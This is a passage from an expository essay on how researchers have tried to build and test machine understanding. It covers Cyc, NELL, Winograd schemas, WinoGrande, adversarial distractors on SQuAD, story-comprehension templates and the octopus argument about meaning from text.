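In the 1980s, companies were buying expert systems, programs that applied rules supplied by human specialists. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Melanie Mitchell, 2021) explains that these systems often failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on common sense without noticing, so they never put it into the rules. Lenat's earlier programs, AM and Eurisko, invented new concepts out of old ones, but according to *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018), he never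 ran them for long because he had determined that they would soon stop improving.

Lenat's plan for Cyc had three stages. First, his staff would enter everyday knowledge by hand, the sort that nobody bothers to put in an encyclopedia. Once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it would understand ordinary text and learn most of the rest by reading. Finally, when it had learned what people knew about a subject, it would do experiments to find out more.

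Cyc's staff wrote its knowledge in a logical language. One basic rule, in simplified notation, is:

isa(x, A) and genls(A, B) → isa(x, B)

Here "isa" means that a thing belongs to a class, and "genls" means that every member of the first class also belongs to the second. If Cyc has the facts that the thing in the yard is a tree and that all trees are plants, it can infer that the thing is a plant. If it also has the statement that plants eventually die, it can conclude that this tree will die, although nobody entered that conclusion. The HALO project, which Stephen Baker compared with Watson, reasoned in a similar way, but only about school chemistry.

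A well-known anecdote shows how much knowledge such a system needs. Cyc was processing a story about a man named Fred who was shaving with an electric razor. It had a rule that people have no electrical parts, so it asked whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. The question was sensible because the statements Cyc had were in conflict, but a child would not need to ask it. Someone on the staff had to work out what was missing and add it.

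Cyc had about a million statements by the mid-1990s and about 25 million by 2017, after well over a thousand person-years of work. Lenat's company, Cycorp, built tools that searched the web for facts to fill gaps. But people had written most of the knowledge by hand, and when Lenat died in 2023, Cyc had still not reached the stage of learning mainly by reading.

The plan was circular because a program needs common sense to turn a sentence into a new Cyc statement. It must decide what each word means and supply what the writer left out. Cyc's existing statements were supposed to make this possible, but nobody could say how many would be enough. Perhaps 25 million were too few, or perhaps, as Winograd and Flores would have predicted, no number would have been enough. In either case, a very large store of common-sense statements did not by itself produce a program that could read well enough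 to take over from Cyc's staff.

### NELL: learning by reading from the first day

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) built NELL to learn from web pages without first giving it common sense. In *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, they started it with 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport, each with 10 to 15 examples. Its task was to find more examples in 500 million web pages and use them to get better at finding others.

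This method easily goes wrong. Slides by Tom Mitchell (2010), one of NELL's builders, show a program that starts with Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle and Cupertino as examples of cities. From these it learns that cities appear after "mayor of" and "live in". The second phrase leads it to San Francisco, but also to "denial", from "live in denial". "Denial" then leads it to the phrase "traits such as", which adds anxiety and selfishness to its list of cities.

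NELL's answer was to have several learners that checked and taught one another. In the first version there were four:

- one learned phrases, such as "mayor of X";
- one looked for web lists and tables that included known examples, and took the other entries;
- one learned what names look like, for instance that many names ending in "-burgh" are cities;
- one looked for rules connecting the facts NELL already had.

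A city that the first learner found in a sentence could help the second recognise a list of cities, and the names on that list gave the first learner new examples for learning more phrases. Their conclusions also had to satisfy constraints. If nothing can be both an emotion and a city, evidence that denial is an emotion counts against its being a city. Similarly, the relation "this zoo is in that city" can only link a zoo to a city.

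NELL accepted a candidate as a belief if one learner gave it a probability above 0.9 or if several learners proposed it with less confidence. For the phrase learner, the probability was 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of accepted phrases the candidate had been found with. Three phrases gave 0.875, so a candidate needed four (about 0.94) to be accepted on this learner's evidence alone. Agreement between learners is valuable if their mistakes are unrelated. Two learners that are each wrong 10 percent of the time would then both be wrong only 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

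After 67 days, NELL had 242,453 beliefs. Carlson and colleagues checked 100 from each third of the run. Multiplying the number of new beliefs in each third by the share of its sample that was correct gives a rough count of the true ones.

| Iterations | Beliefs added | Precision | Correct beliefs added (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 80,000 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 55,000 |
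| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 43,000 |

The fall from 90 to 57 percent is far too large to be chance, even with samples of only 100. Precision fell partly because NELL found the easy facts first, but also because it treated its own mistakes as facts to learn from. After learning that cookies are baked goods, it picked up the phrase "X are enabled in" from pages about web browsers, which led it to "persistent cookies". The learner that classified names by their appearance also labeled this a baked good, because the phrase ended in "cookies", so NELL accepted it. The two learners had made the same mistake for related reasons, which the design was meant to prevent. Precision for cities was still 96 percent in the last third, but for card games it fell from 40 percent to zero, as NELL filled the category with phrases from casino spam.

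NELL ran for years after that, with more categories, more web pages and new learners, including one for images. By July 2017 it had about 117 million beliefs, but only 3.81 million of them, about 3 percent, were high-confidence. Mitchell and colleagues also tested how well it read at 12 points between 2010 and 2016, judging about 11,000 beliefs by hand. Their score, from 0 to 1, is higher when correct beliefs are near the top of NELL's ranked list. It rose over the years, though it apparently never got above 0.6. The score can't be compared directly with the percentages in the table, but its rise is good evidence that NELL's reading improved in the long run.

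It is less clear how much of the improvement NELL made without human help. In the first 67 days, a person spent a few minutes after every tenth iteration reviewing its rules, and rejected 8 percent of them. Over the first 802 iterations, people sent in 85,088 corrections, nearly all of them marking a belief as wrong. These people were mostly project members at first, and later mostly visitors to NELL's website and Twitter followers. Mitchell and colleagues excluded every item that had received such feedback from their tests, but NELL had still trained on the corrections. They point out that corrections became rarer as accuracy rose, which suggests that NELL did not depend on a constant supply. However, nobody ran a second NELL without corrections for comparison.

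NELL's basic limit was the way it read. It relied on the web repeating the same facts in many different ways, so it could skip any sentence that was too complicated. As a result, it soon ran out of common facts. Its list of emotions began with "gladness" and "loneliness" and ended up with "incredible lightness" and "cavilingness". It also kept looking for new countries long after it had found nearly all of them, because it could not detect that it was finished. The restaurant story would have been useless to it, because no other page repeats what happened to that man and his hamburger, and NELL could not represent time or place, so it could not keep track of him. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to add "micro-reading", the close analysis of single sentences and passages, which would have been much closer to what people mean by reading.

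### Can a first step mislead?

Doubts about this kind of progress are almost as old as AI. In 1959 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program that would reason from common-sense facts, as Cyc later did. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel replied that the gap between McCarthy's general plan and what he had achieved, even in one simple example, was enormous. He was not persuaded that McCarthy had taken even the first step towards closing it. *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012) reproduces the discussion.

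The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that AI has been moving along a continuum since its first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress towards real intelligence. Melanie Mitchell quotes his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. One of her modern examples is IBM's description of Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems".

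SHRDLU fits this description well. It conversed so well because it had complete information about a closed world, which no larger subject would offer. NELL is a harder case because it did get better at its task for years. But its task was to collect facts repeated on many web pages, and even doing that perfectly would not have enabled it to follow a story.

The fallacy is a bad inference, but pointing it out does not show that a given route must fail. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) recounts, for example, that Dreyfus saw definite signs of stagnation in machine translation, game playing and pattern recognition in the 1960s. He was right about the programs of the time, but all three fields later made huge advances, largely through neural networks rather than by extending those programs. Similarly, SHRDLU's failure to grow is evidence against writing a program for every concept,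 but not against the possibility of a machine that converses about everything.

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same difficulty. They suggested that the abilities behind human-level intelligence depend heavily on one another. A machine that needs ten components might be badly impaired with eight and do almost nothing with six or seven. They also supposed that some simpler, specialised program will do better than the incomplete general one on any single task, and therefore on any test of partial progress. If they are right, a lack of impressive results does not mean that a project is on the wrong path.

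Their argument explains how Watson could win a quiz while lacking most of the six requirements. SHRDLU also gives it some support. To answer "When did you pick it up?", the program needed its grammar, its record of the conversation and its memory of past goals. But it could have obeyed simple commands without remembering its goals, so the dependence was only partial. Goertzel and Wigmore compare an unfinished system to two-thirds of a human brain, which they say may not be much use. Yet people with global aphasia can lose nearly all their language and keep other abilities. They developed these abilities with a healthy brain, so the comparison with an unfinished machine isn't exact, but it does count against the idea that everything fails together.

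If poor results are no evidence against a project, it is also hard to see what would be, short of decades of failure. The argument suited Goertzel and Wigmore, who were building their own general system, OpenCog, though they said they would love to have a good test of intermediate progress. A reader of their post suggested testing a system on many different tasks at once, which would at least make it harder for a specialised program to win. Goertzel replied that the ranking would then depend on how much each task counted.

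### Turing's child machine

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a different way to start small, which was to program something like a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educate it. He compared the child's mind to a new notebook with many blank pages, and thought it might be simple enough to program. An experimenter would try one such machine, see how well it learned, and then try a better one. This route is incremental, but the machine acquires most of its abilities by learning.

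In a 1947 lecture that Sterrett highlights in *Turing and the Integration of Human and Machine Intelligence*, Turing said that the machine being educated "must be allowed to have contact with human beings" so that it could adapt to their standards. In a report the next year, he wrote that a person isolated from other people develops no intellectual power. He also imagined a wolf born with a human cortex by mutation, and doubted that it would have any advantage unless it lived among other wolves that could speak.

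By this standard, SHRDLU and Cyc were attempts to build an adult mind directly. NELL was closer to a child's mind, but it received little teaching. Its builders left it to run on its own for its first six months, apart from the brief checks of its rules. Later, as Sterrett notes, visitors to its website could mark a belief as correct or incorrect but could not revise it or ask questions about it. In January 2014, NELL assigned 99.2 percent confidence to the claim that Ross Perot, who had lost two presidential elections, held the office of president. None of the three projects combined a general learner with years of conversation, so none tested Turing's proposal.

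They do provide evidence about a related claim, that knowledge makes further learning easier. Mitchell and colleagues built NELL on this idea, pointing out that people learn to walk before they run, and that what they learn first helps with what comes next. In one clear example, NELL used facts about athletes, teams and leagues to learn the rule that an athlete who plays for a team probably plays in that team's league. It could then add facts that it had never read.

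If the effect were strong, growth should have sped up. Turing compared ideas to neutrons entering an atomic pile. The disturbance they cause dies away in a small pile but keeps growing in one above a critical size. If each new belief leads to 0.8 others on average, one belief produces a total of five, counting itself (1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5). If each leads to more than one on average, the total grows without limit.

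NELL seems to have stayed below the critical size. The estimated number of correct beliefs it added fell by almost half during the first 67 days. It added about 3,700 beliefs per iteration over its first 66 iterations, and gained about 3,600 high-confidence beliefs per iteration over all 1,064 iterations up to July 2017. It learned no faster even though it had far more knowledge to build on, more text to read and more learners. The comparison is rough, because later versions could also delete beliefs and the remaining facts were harder to find. But NELL used its existing beliefs to find new ones, so one mistake could lead to another, as with the persistent cookies.

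Another obstacle, according to Mitchell and colleagues, was that some parts of NELL could not learn, such as its procedure for finding noun phrases in a text. A system will eventually stop improving if further progress requires changing a part that is fixed. People also had to add new kinds of learning task by hand once NELL was ready for them. SHRDLU and Cyc depended even more on parts that their programmers had designed. These cases therefore provide little evidence about systems that learn almost everything from data, such as language models, which have grown mainly through more data and computing power.

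## Tests built to require understanding: pronoun puzzles and short stories

Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis on SHRDLU also discussed a sentence from outside the blocks world: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers assume "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", readers assume it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers must be using something else, presumably what they know about councils and protests. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made up of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge. He wanted questions that a machine could not answer without common sense. Ten years later, a team that included David Ferrucci, who had led the work on Watson, tried something similar with short stories.

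### How one word changes the answer

The best-known pair begins, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The program has to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain the reasoning behind this design, which two of them had helped to develop. Suppose a program always chooses the noun nearer to the pronoun. In the trophy sentence it will always choose the suitcase, which is right for "small" and wrong for "large". The examiner picks one version of each pair at random, so its expected score is 50 percent, no better than guessing. Every other cue in the words the two versions share fails for the same reason. Only the changed word can help, and Levesque thought using it would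 take knowledge, in this case that an object won't go into a container if the object is too big or the container is too small.

The changed word could also give the answer away too easily, so Levesque added further conditions. He excluded pairs like "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]", because pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. He also excluded an example in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together in text. Both versions also had to sound so natural that a reader might not notice the ambiguity.

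Few sentences meet all these conditions. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection in the summer of 2010, managed about three pairs an hour. He had to abandon one pair, which said that Tom's books are full of mistakes and "some of them are quite [foolish/worthless]", because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book". The standard collection has only 273 sentences.

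Levesque offered the test as an alternative to the Turing test that doesn't require anyone to judge a conversation. Some of his colleagues had doubts from the start. In February 2011, the month of Watson's match, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever techniques for the puzzles "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could probably crack the test. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, built one of the first systems to do much better than chance.

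### From guessing to 90 percent

The only contest took place in July 2016. The qualifying round used 60 pronoun problems from books and other published texts. Such problems are easier to collect than true Winograd pairs. In one problem of this kind, Mama sits down beside Sarah, and then "she stroked her hair and let the child weep". Six systems entered. The best got 58 percent right and most of the others did no better than chance, so the contest never reached the Winograd pairs. If every problem had two possible answers, someone tossing a coin would do at least as well as the best system about one time in eight.

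Most entrants had given their programs explicit knowledge, but only what the already published examples required. Kocijan and colleagues report that such programs also have trouble translating text into logic. One logic-based system solved 84 percent of the Winograd sentences when people translated the sentences and the background facts by hand, but fewer than half when software did the translation. Cyc had the same problem.

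Researchers using language models could skip this step. In the simplest method, they replace the pronoun with each candidate and have the model calculate which sentence is more probable. If "because the trophy is too large" is the more probable ending, the model's answer is the trophy. Researchers soon improved on this method by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of the task.

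| System | Year | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and web searches | 2018 | 57.1% |
| Early neural language models | 2018 | 63.7% |
| GPT-2, without fine-tuning | 2019 | 70.7% |
| BERT, fine-tuned by Kocijan's team | 2019 | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on a much larger set | 2019 | 90.1% |
| GPT-3, without fine-tuning | 2020 | 88.3% |

People score between about 92 and 96 percent in most studies, so the best systems had nearly caught up three years after the contest. Kocijan and colleagues objected that fine-tuning defeated the purpose of the test, which was to examine programs that were already said to resolve pronouns in general. This objection applies less to GPT-3, which nobody had trained specifically on such sentences.

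### What the scores concealed

Not all of the 273 sentences met Levesque's conditions. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People often repair roofs and seldom repair trees, so a program could answer from that association alone. Researchers found 37 sentences like this, about 14 percent of the set. These shortcuts alone can't explain the high scores, because a program that got all 37 right by association and guessed the rest would score about 57 percent.

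*Back to Square One* (2021), by Yanai Elazar and others, offered three broader explanations: lax scoring, further patterns that survived attempts to remove them, and knowledge that leaked into the models from their training texts. According to Kocijan and colleagues, the models' performance dropped significantly when Elazar's team corrected for these problems. Leakage is a particular danger for an old and famous test. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) report in *WinoWhat* that one large collection of training text contains 58 percent of the test's sentences, and another contains around 30 percent.

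Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the test had met two of its three aims. The sentences were easy for people, and anyone could mark the answers, but a high score did not establish common sense. They thought they had been wrong to assume that, because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun means, a machine would have to as well. A model might have information about sizes that helps with "it" in the trophy sentence but be unable to use that information for packing a suitcase. They also pointed out that models that chose the right answer often could not pick the right explanation for it.

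That last finding, like Elazar's, is about models from before 2022. Kocijan and colleagues noted that Elazar's analysis did not cover the more recent successes of models without fine-tuning. Their criticism of the test still holds, but their statement that there had been little progress in common-sense reasoning describes the systems of that period.

### WinoGrande, a larger and harder set

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, tried to make pronoun puzzles a better test of understanding by building a much larger collection with fewer shortcuts. They paid online workers 40 cents for each pair of sentences and gave each worker a random how-to article as a source of topics. Three other workers then checked each question, which left about 53,000 of the original 77,000.

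The workers were told to avoid obvious word associations, but a collection can contain patterns that aren't noticeable in any one sentence. In one pair, William can climb only beginners' walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is very weak in one version and very strong in the other. A program can solve both versions by matching the favourable word "strong" with the favourable word "advanced", without any information about climbing.

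To find such patterns, Sakaguchi and colleagues developed a filter called AFLITE. They first used about 6,000 questions to fine-tune the language model RoBERTa, and then set those questions aside. The rest of the process had four steps:

1. RoBERTa converted each remaining question into a list of numbers representing its content.
2. The researchers trained 64 very simple classifiers on these numbers, each with a different random selection of 10,000 questions, and had them predict the answers to the others.
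3. If at least 75 percent of the predictions for a question were right, they treated it as too predictable. They removed the 500 most predictable questions.
4. They repeated the process until a round found fewer than 500 to remove.

Only 12,282 questions remained, of which 1,767 became the test set. In one of them, Robert got up at nine and Samuel got up at six, so "he" had less (or more) time to get ready for school.

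At release, RoBERTa scored 79.1 percent on the test set and people scored 94 percent. When RoBERTa received only the words around the blank, it scored exactly 50 percent, so the filter had removed the simplest shortcuts. But RoBERTa reached 79.1 percent after training on about 41,000 questions, most of which the filter had rejected. It did no better than chance when trained only on the 9,248 questions that survived the filter, but scored 75 percent when trained on about 10,000 unfiltered ones. From these scores, we can't tell whether RoBERTa learned patterns that the filter had only partly removed from the test or needed easy examples before it could learn from hard ones.

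WinoGrande also helped models beat the older test sooner, because RoBERTa trained on it before scoring 90.1 percent on Levesque's sentences. By 2021 a fine-tuned model called UNICORN had scored about 91 percent on WinoGrande itself. Kocijan and colleagues also found that many WinoGrande questions broke Levesque's rules. One mentions square tablecloths and then asks whether the tables or the tablecloths were square. By their count, more than half of the questions left after filtering had lost their paired question, so a cue in the words the pair shared was no longer guaranteed to fail half the time.

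### Recent results on pronoun puzzles

The newest scores come from *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues, 2025), which reports results for 12 models on the English test set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7 percent, level with the human score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.6 percent, GPT-4.1 85.4 percent and GPT-5 83.5 percent. The comparison is uneven because Claude ran in its default thinking mode, while GPT-5 had to answer without reasoning first. Stronger models have since replaced all of these.

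There is little room left for improvement. While translating the test, Ojastu and colleagues found 89 questions that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. A system that answered every other question correctly and guessed on these would score about 97.5 percent. Oddly, UNICORN, a specialised model from 2021, outscored GPT-5, which is far more capable at almost everything else. UNICORN had trained on tens of thousands of similar questions, while GPT-5 was given only three examples. Goertzel and Wigmore had expected specialised programs to beat more general ones on single tasks, and the ranking here is a poor guide to which system understands more.

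The Estonian results help to rule out the explanation that the leading models scored well because they had memorised the English questions or relied on which English words tend to occur together. If so, a new translation by hand should have lowered their scores sharply, but the five commercial models averaged 87.8 percent in Estonian and 88.2 percent in English. The translators had repaired the faulty questions, which probably raised the Estonian scores slightly, but not by enough to hide a large fall. The larger open models lost about five points on average, although they may have been worse at Estonian.

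Other recent work is less favourable. Gevers and colleagues rewrote WinoGrande questions so that the blank came at the end, and every model they tested did worse. Llama 2 70B, the best of them, fell from 78 to 70 percent. Part of the fall may come from the method. The researchers scored the original questions by how probable the model found the words after the blank, but scored the rewritten ones by the probability of the answer itself. All three checkers agreed in approving only 85 of a sample of 100 rewritten sentences. The models were also old by 2025. Gevers and colleagues also found that memorisation had very little effect on WinoGrande scores, which agrees with the Estonian results.

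Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, reached a similar conclusion about pronouns and other expressions that refer to the same thing. The models he tested did well on standard tests but often failed after slight changes of context that one would not expect to trouble a person. They therefore did not meet the third condition in Ray Choudhury's definition of human-level competence.

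Porada also cites a warning against predicting failure too confidently. In 2022, researchers estimated from the results of a language model called Gopher that it would need at least 2 quadrillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to match people on WinoGrande. That is about 5,000 times as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model has. Fine-tuned models had already come close by then, and three years later Claude reached the human score with only a few examples. The estimate was for larger versions of one kind of model, but developers had also changed how they trained models in the meantime.

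### Distracting sentences

Other tests have shortcuts too, as pronoun puzzles do. SQuAD is a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. In 2017 the best system had an F1 score of 84.7, compared with 91.2 for people. A program might do well by finding a sentence that resembles the question and copying a name or date from it.

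In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested systems by adding one irrelevant sentence to the end of each paragraph. In one paragraph, John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. A leading system answered correctly. Then the researchers added, "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The new sentence is about a different person, number and game, but the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

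A program produced these sentences from the questions. For a question about which ABC division handled domestic television distribution, the program changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign". It then combined the altered question with a false answer of a suitable type, "Central Park", to form a statement. Online workers corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that contradicted the true answer. This produced up to five distractors per question, and Jia and Liang used whichever one made the system's answer worst.

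Adding distractors lowered the average F1 score of 16 systems from 75.4 to 36.4 on 1,000 questions. People's score fell from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because the method counted the worst result out of several attempts, and people make occasional slips. With a single distractor picked at random, people scored 89.2 and the systems averaged about 47. Jia and Liang also used a program to search for ten-word strings that would confuse four of the systems, whether or not the words made sense, and those four systems' average fell below 7.

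This is unusually clear evidence of a shortcut, because the original paragraph, the question and the right answer all stayed the same. The systems had been matching words, as some of Watson's scorers did. Watson also had a scorer that compared grammatical structure. But the best systems of 2017 had learned their methods from data, and they had seldom needed to compare structure to answer SQuAD's questions.

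Every system in the experiment is long out of date, so the result doesn't show that current models would make the same mistake.

### Deciding what a reader should understand

Researchers usually responded to shortcuts by writing harder questions, such as ones that required facts from several paragraphs, arithmetic, or common sense. Dunietz and colleagues, who worked at Ferrucci's company Elemental Cognition, thought this was the wrong approach. They compared it to training as a sprinter by copying whatever exercises seem hard at the gym. Some of the exercises may help, but nobody has worked out which ones a sprinter needs.

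Dunietz and colleagues found the same gap in each of the usual ways of collecting questions. Workers who invent questions look for interesting ones. Search engine queries come from people who haven't read the passage, so the queries cover only a little of it. Exams for people omit whatever people find obvious. Programs can generate questions systematically, but their designers had mostly chosen a form of reasoning to test, such as combining two facts, rather than the information a reader should have. Dunietz and colleagues argued that the number of reasoning steps does not matter in itself. If a legal assistant program needs the location of an accident, it needs it whether the text states the location or the reader must infer it.

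So they proposed deciding what a reader should take from a text before writing questions about it. For stories, they drew up the Template of Understanding, which covers space, time, causes and motives. They chose stories because many practical texts, including medical histories and customer complaints, are stories of a sort. Fiction also has the advantage that a system can't look up what happened.

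One of the stories comes from an English exam for Chinese students. Mr. Green is driving one evening, looking for the Sun Hotel. He asks an old man at the roadside, who offers to show him the way and gets in. After about twelve miles, the old man has him stop at a small house, which turns out to be the old man's own. He explains only then that the hotel is nine miles back, on the left. Here is the template filled in for this story.

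| Part | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Space | On which side did they pass the hotel? | On the right, since it will be on the left when Mr. Green drives back |
| Time | When did they pass it? | About three miles after the old man got in, and well before they reached his house |
| Causes | Why did the car end up at the house rather than the hotel? | Mr. Green followed the old man's directions, which led to the house, and he didn't know the area well enough to notice |
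| Motives | Why did the old man get in rather than just give directions? | With directions alone, Mr. Green would have driven off without him; by going along he got a lift home |

The story states none of these answers directly. A full record would also explain each step, down to general facts such as "people like to be driven home." Dunietz and colleagues had five annotators write such records for 12 stories to see whether people could agree on them. The annotators cited mostly the same causes and general facts but arranged them differently, and sometimes left out facts that seemed obvious. They agreed more often on questions about space if they drew a sketch first.

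### The experiment with two stories

Dunietz and colleagues then tested XLNet, a 2019 language model. They had fine-tuned it on RACE, the collection of exam questions that includes the story of Mr. Green, and it answered 81.75 percent of RACE's ordinary questions correctly. For the new test, they used the template to write 201 multiple-choice questions about two RACE stories. The questions came in 98 groups, usually pairs, and those within each group asked for the same information in different words. Two colleagues without technical degrees took the test for comparison.

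| | XLNet | Chance | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question counted separately | 37% | 15% | 96% |
| Every question in a group correct | 20% | 4% | 93% |
| Space and time, counted separately | 33% | 20% | 93% |
| Causes and motives, counted separately | 38% | 13% | 97% |

The scores for whole groups are the most informative. If XLNet had been right about 37 percent of the facts however they were worded, and wrong about the rest, it would have got about 37 percent of the groups right. If its success on one wording had been unrelated to its success on another, it would have got about 14 percent of the pairs right (0.37 × 0.37). Its actual result of 20 percent is much closer to 14 percent, so many of its correct answers probably depended on how the question was worded.

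It is less certain that the content of the questions caused the fall from 82 to 37 percent, because the researchers also made the wrong answers harder to reject. Some differed from the right answer by only a word or two, and others reused phrases from the story. The questions had an average of 5.1 options, compared with four in RACE. XLNet could handle only four at a time, so the researchers split longer questions into parts and gave credit only if it chose the right answer in every part. They adjusted the figure for chance, but not for the added difficulty. RACE's own questions about Mr. Green also include one about motive, namely why the old man let him drive past the hotel. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to write equally tricky wrong answers for ordinary questions and see how far XLNet's score fell.

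The study was also very small. Its two hundred questions all concern two stories, so a model that misread one story would get many related questions wrong. One annotator drafted the questions, and only two people provided the human scores. Dunietz and colleagues called the study a pilot. They tested only one model and expected similar ones to do no better, which was reasonable in 2020.

*CogME* (2021) drew on the template's four elements in proposing a test of how well machines understand stories in videos, though it argued that video needs a rather different template. The XLNet scores are now out of date, because later models are far more capable. Repeating the test with the same questions would not measure those models fairly, because Dunietz and colleagues published the questions in 2020, many with the answers marked, and a recent model may have been trained on them. A new test would need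 unpublished stories, several wordings of each question, and, for comparison, ordinary questions with equally tempting wrong answers.

### Is a better test still question answering?

Like *Jeopardy!*, all these tests give the system text and get back an answer. The objection that a perfect score would therefore prove only that the system is good at answering questions is partly right. No set of written questions can show that a system connects the word "suitcase" with actual suitcases, and questions asked outside a conversation reveal little about common ground. A test that ends after an hour also can't show what the system will remember next month.

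But different questions test different abilities. Watson's method of searching for supporting texts would be useless for both Mr. Green's story and the restaurant story, so a question about an unpublished story can test something that a trivia question does not. How much it tests depends on whether the system could have found the answer without understanding the story. Examiners rarely worry about this with people because they know roughly how people arrive at an answer, but they have to check machines. Jia and Liang did this by adding a sentence, and Dunietz and colleagues did it by rewording the question.

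A high score is weak evidence of understanding if nobody has looked for shortcuts. Low scores also need checking, because they may result from faulty questions, such as the 89 in WinoGrande, or from an awkward format.

Both Kocijan's team and Dunietz's doubted that multiple choice could ever be enough. Kocijan and colleagues suggested free-form answers to questions about long documents, new tasks that the system must carry out from spoken or written instructions, or an examiner who questions the system interactively. Dunietz and colleagues imagined a suspicious examiner who knows the usual shortcuts and rephrases questions to expose them. Such tests cost more, and examiners may disagree about the marks, the problem Levesque had hoped to avoid.

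An examiner could ask whether the man in the restaurant story ate his hamburger, then ask again after adding that the waiter ran after him with a fresh one, and again after adding that the man was a vegetarian who had ordered for his son. If a system kept giving sensible answers through dozens of unplanned changes, its success would be hard to explain unless it had something that works like a situation model.

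## Can meaning be learned from text alone? The octopus argument and a 2026 theorem

Some researchers think that a system trained only on text could never connect a word such as "suitcase" with actual suitcases, however good its answers were. The best-known argument for this, published in 2020, is a story about an octopus. In August 2026, two other researchers proved a theorem about a related limit. Their main result is sound, but it concerns how well anyone can interpret a single utterance without its context, rather than what a system can learn from text.

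### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen any of the things A and B mention, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies to A accurately. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

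At first A notices nothing, because small talk about daily life only has to be coherent. Then she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. B used to answer messages about ropes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that, and A supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, and she grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, and that A would realize this if she survived long enough.

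The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form (sounds, marks or bytes) and something outside language, above all what speakers intend to communicate.
2. A language model, which Bender and Koller define as a system trained only to predict text, learns from form alone.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to work out what it relates to.

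They conclude that such a model cannot learn meaning, no matter how much text it has.

The argument draws heavily on two older ones. In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions written in Chinese by following a book of rules. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he understands none of it. Searle's conclusion is supposed to hold however good the answers are, so it was no help in judging Watson. Bender and Koller make a riskier claim, that a system trained only on form would eventually give bad answers. Their third premise comes from Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, which he illustrated with the learner who has only a Chinese dictionary. Bender and Koller add that language models have no access to meaning even during training, which uses only form, whereas whoever wrote Searle's rule book presumably knew Chinese.

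The prediction about bad answers has not held up well. When Bender and Koller sent A's plea about the bear to GPT-2, a leading language model of the time, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" It also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", a task they thought was beyond any pure language model. Two years later, *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cited language models that solved complex quantitative problems. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears too, but they are weaker evidence against the argument because companies train them on more than text prediction. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning from photographs, interaction with people, or even reading-comprehension tests with marked answers.

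The bear story is also less convincing than it looks, because B can't see the bear either. B can help A only with words, and much of what B needs to know, such as that a long, sharp stick keeps an attacker at a distance, is in books. The octopus clearly can't pick a stick out of a pile of objects, at least until someone shows it a few sticks, but the story doesn't establish that it can't give good advice about them. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that an octopus that joins a conversation because it is lonely must already have some idea of what communication is. That is a fair objection to the story, but the three premises don't depend on the octopus's loneliness.

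Two smaller thought experiments support the third premise better. In one, a model trains on all the Java programs on GitHub, without seeing what any of them does, and then has to run one. In the other, a model trains on English text and a separate set of photographs, with nothing linking the two, and then has to count the jumping dogs in a picture. Bender and Koller call these tests "ridiculous" and say that this is their point. Nothing in the training data links the program to its output or the word "dog" to dogs.

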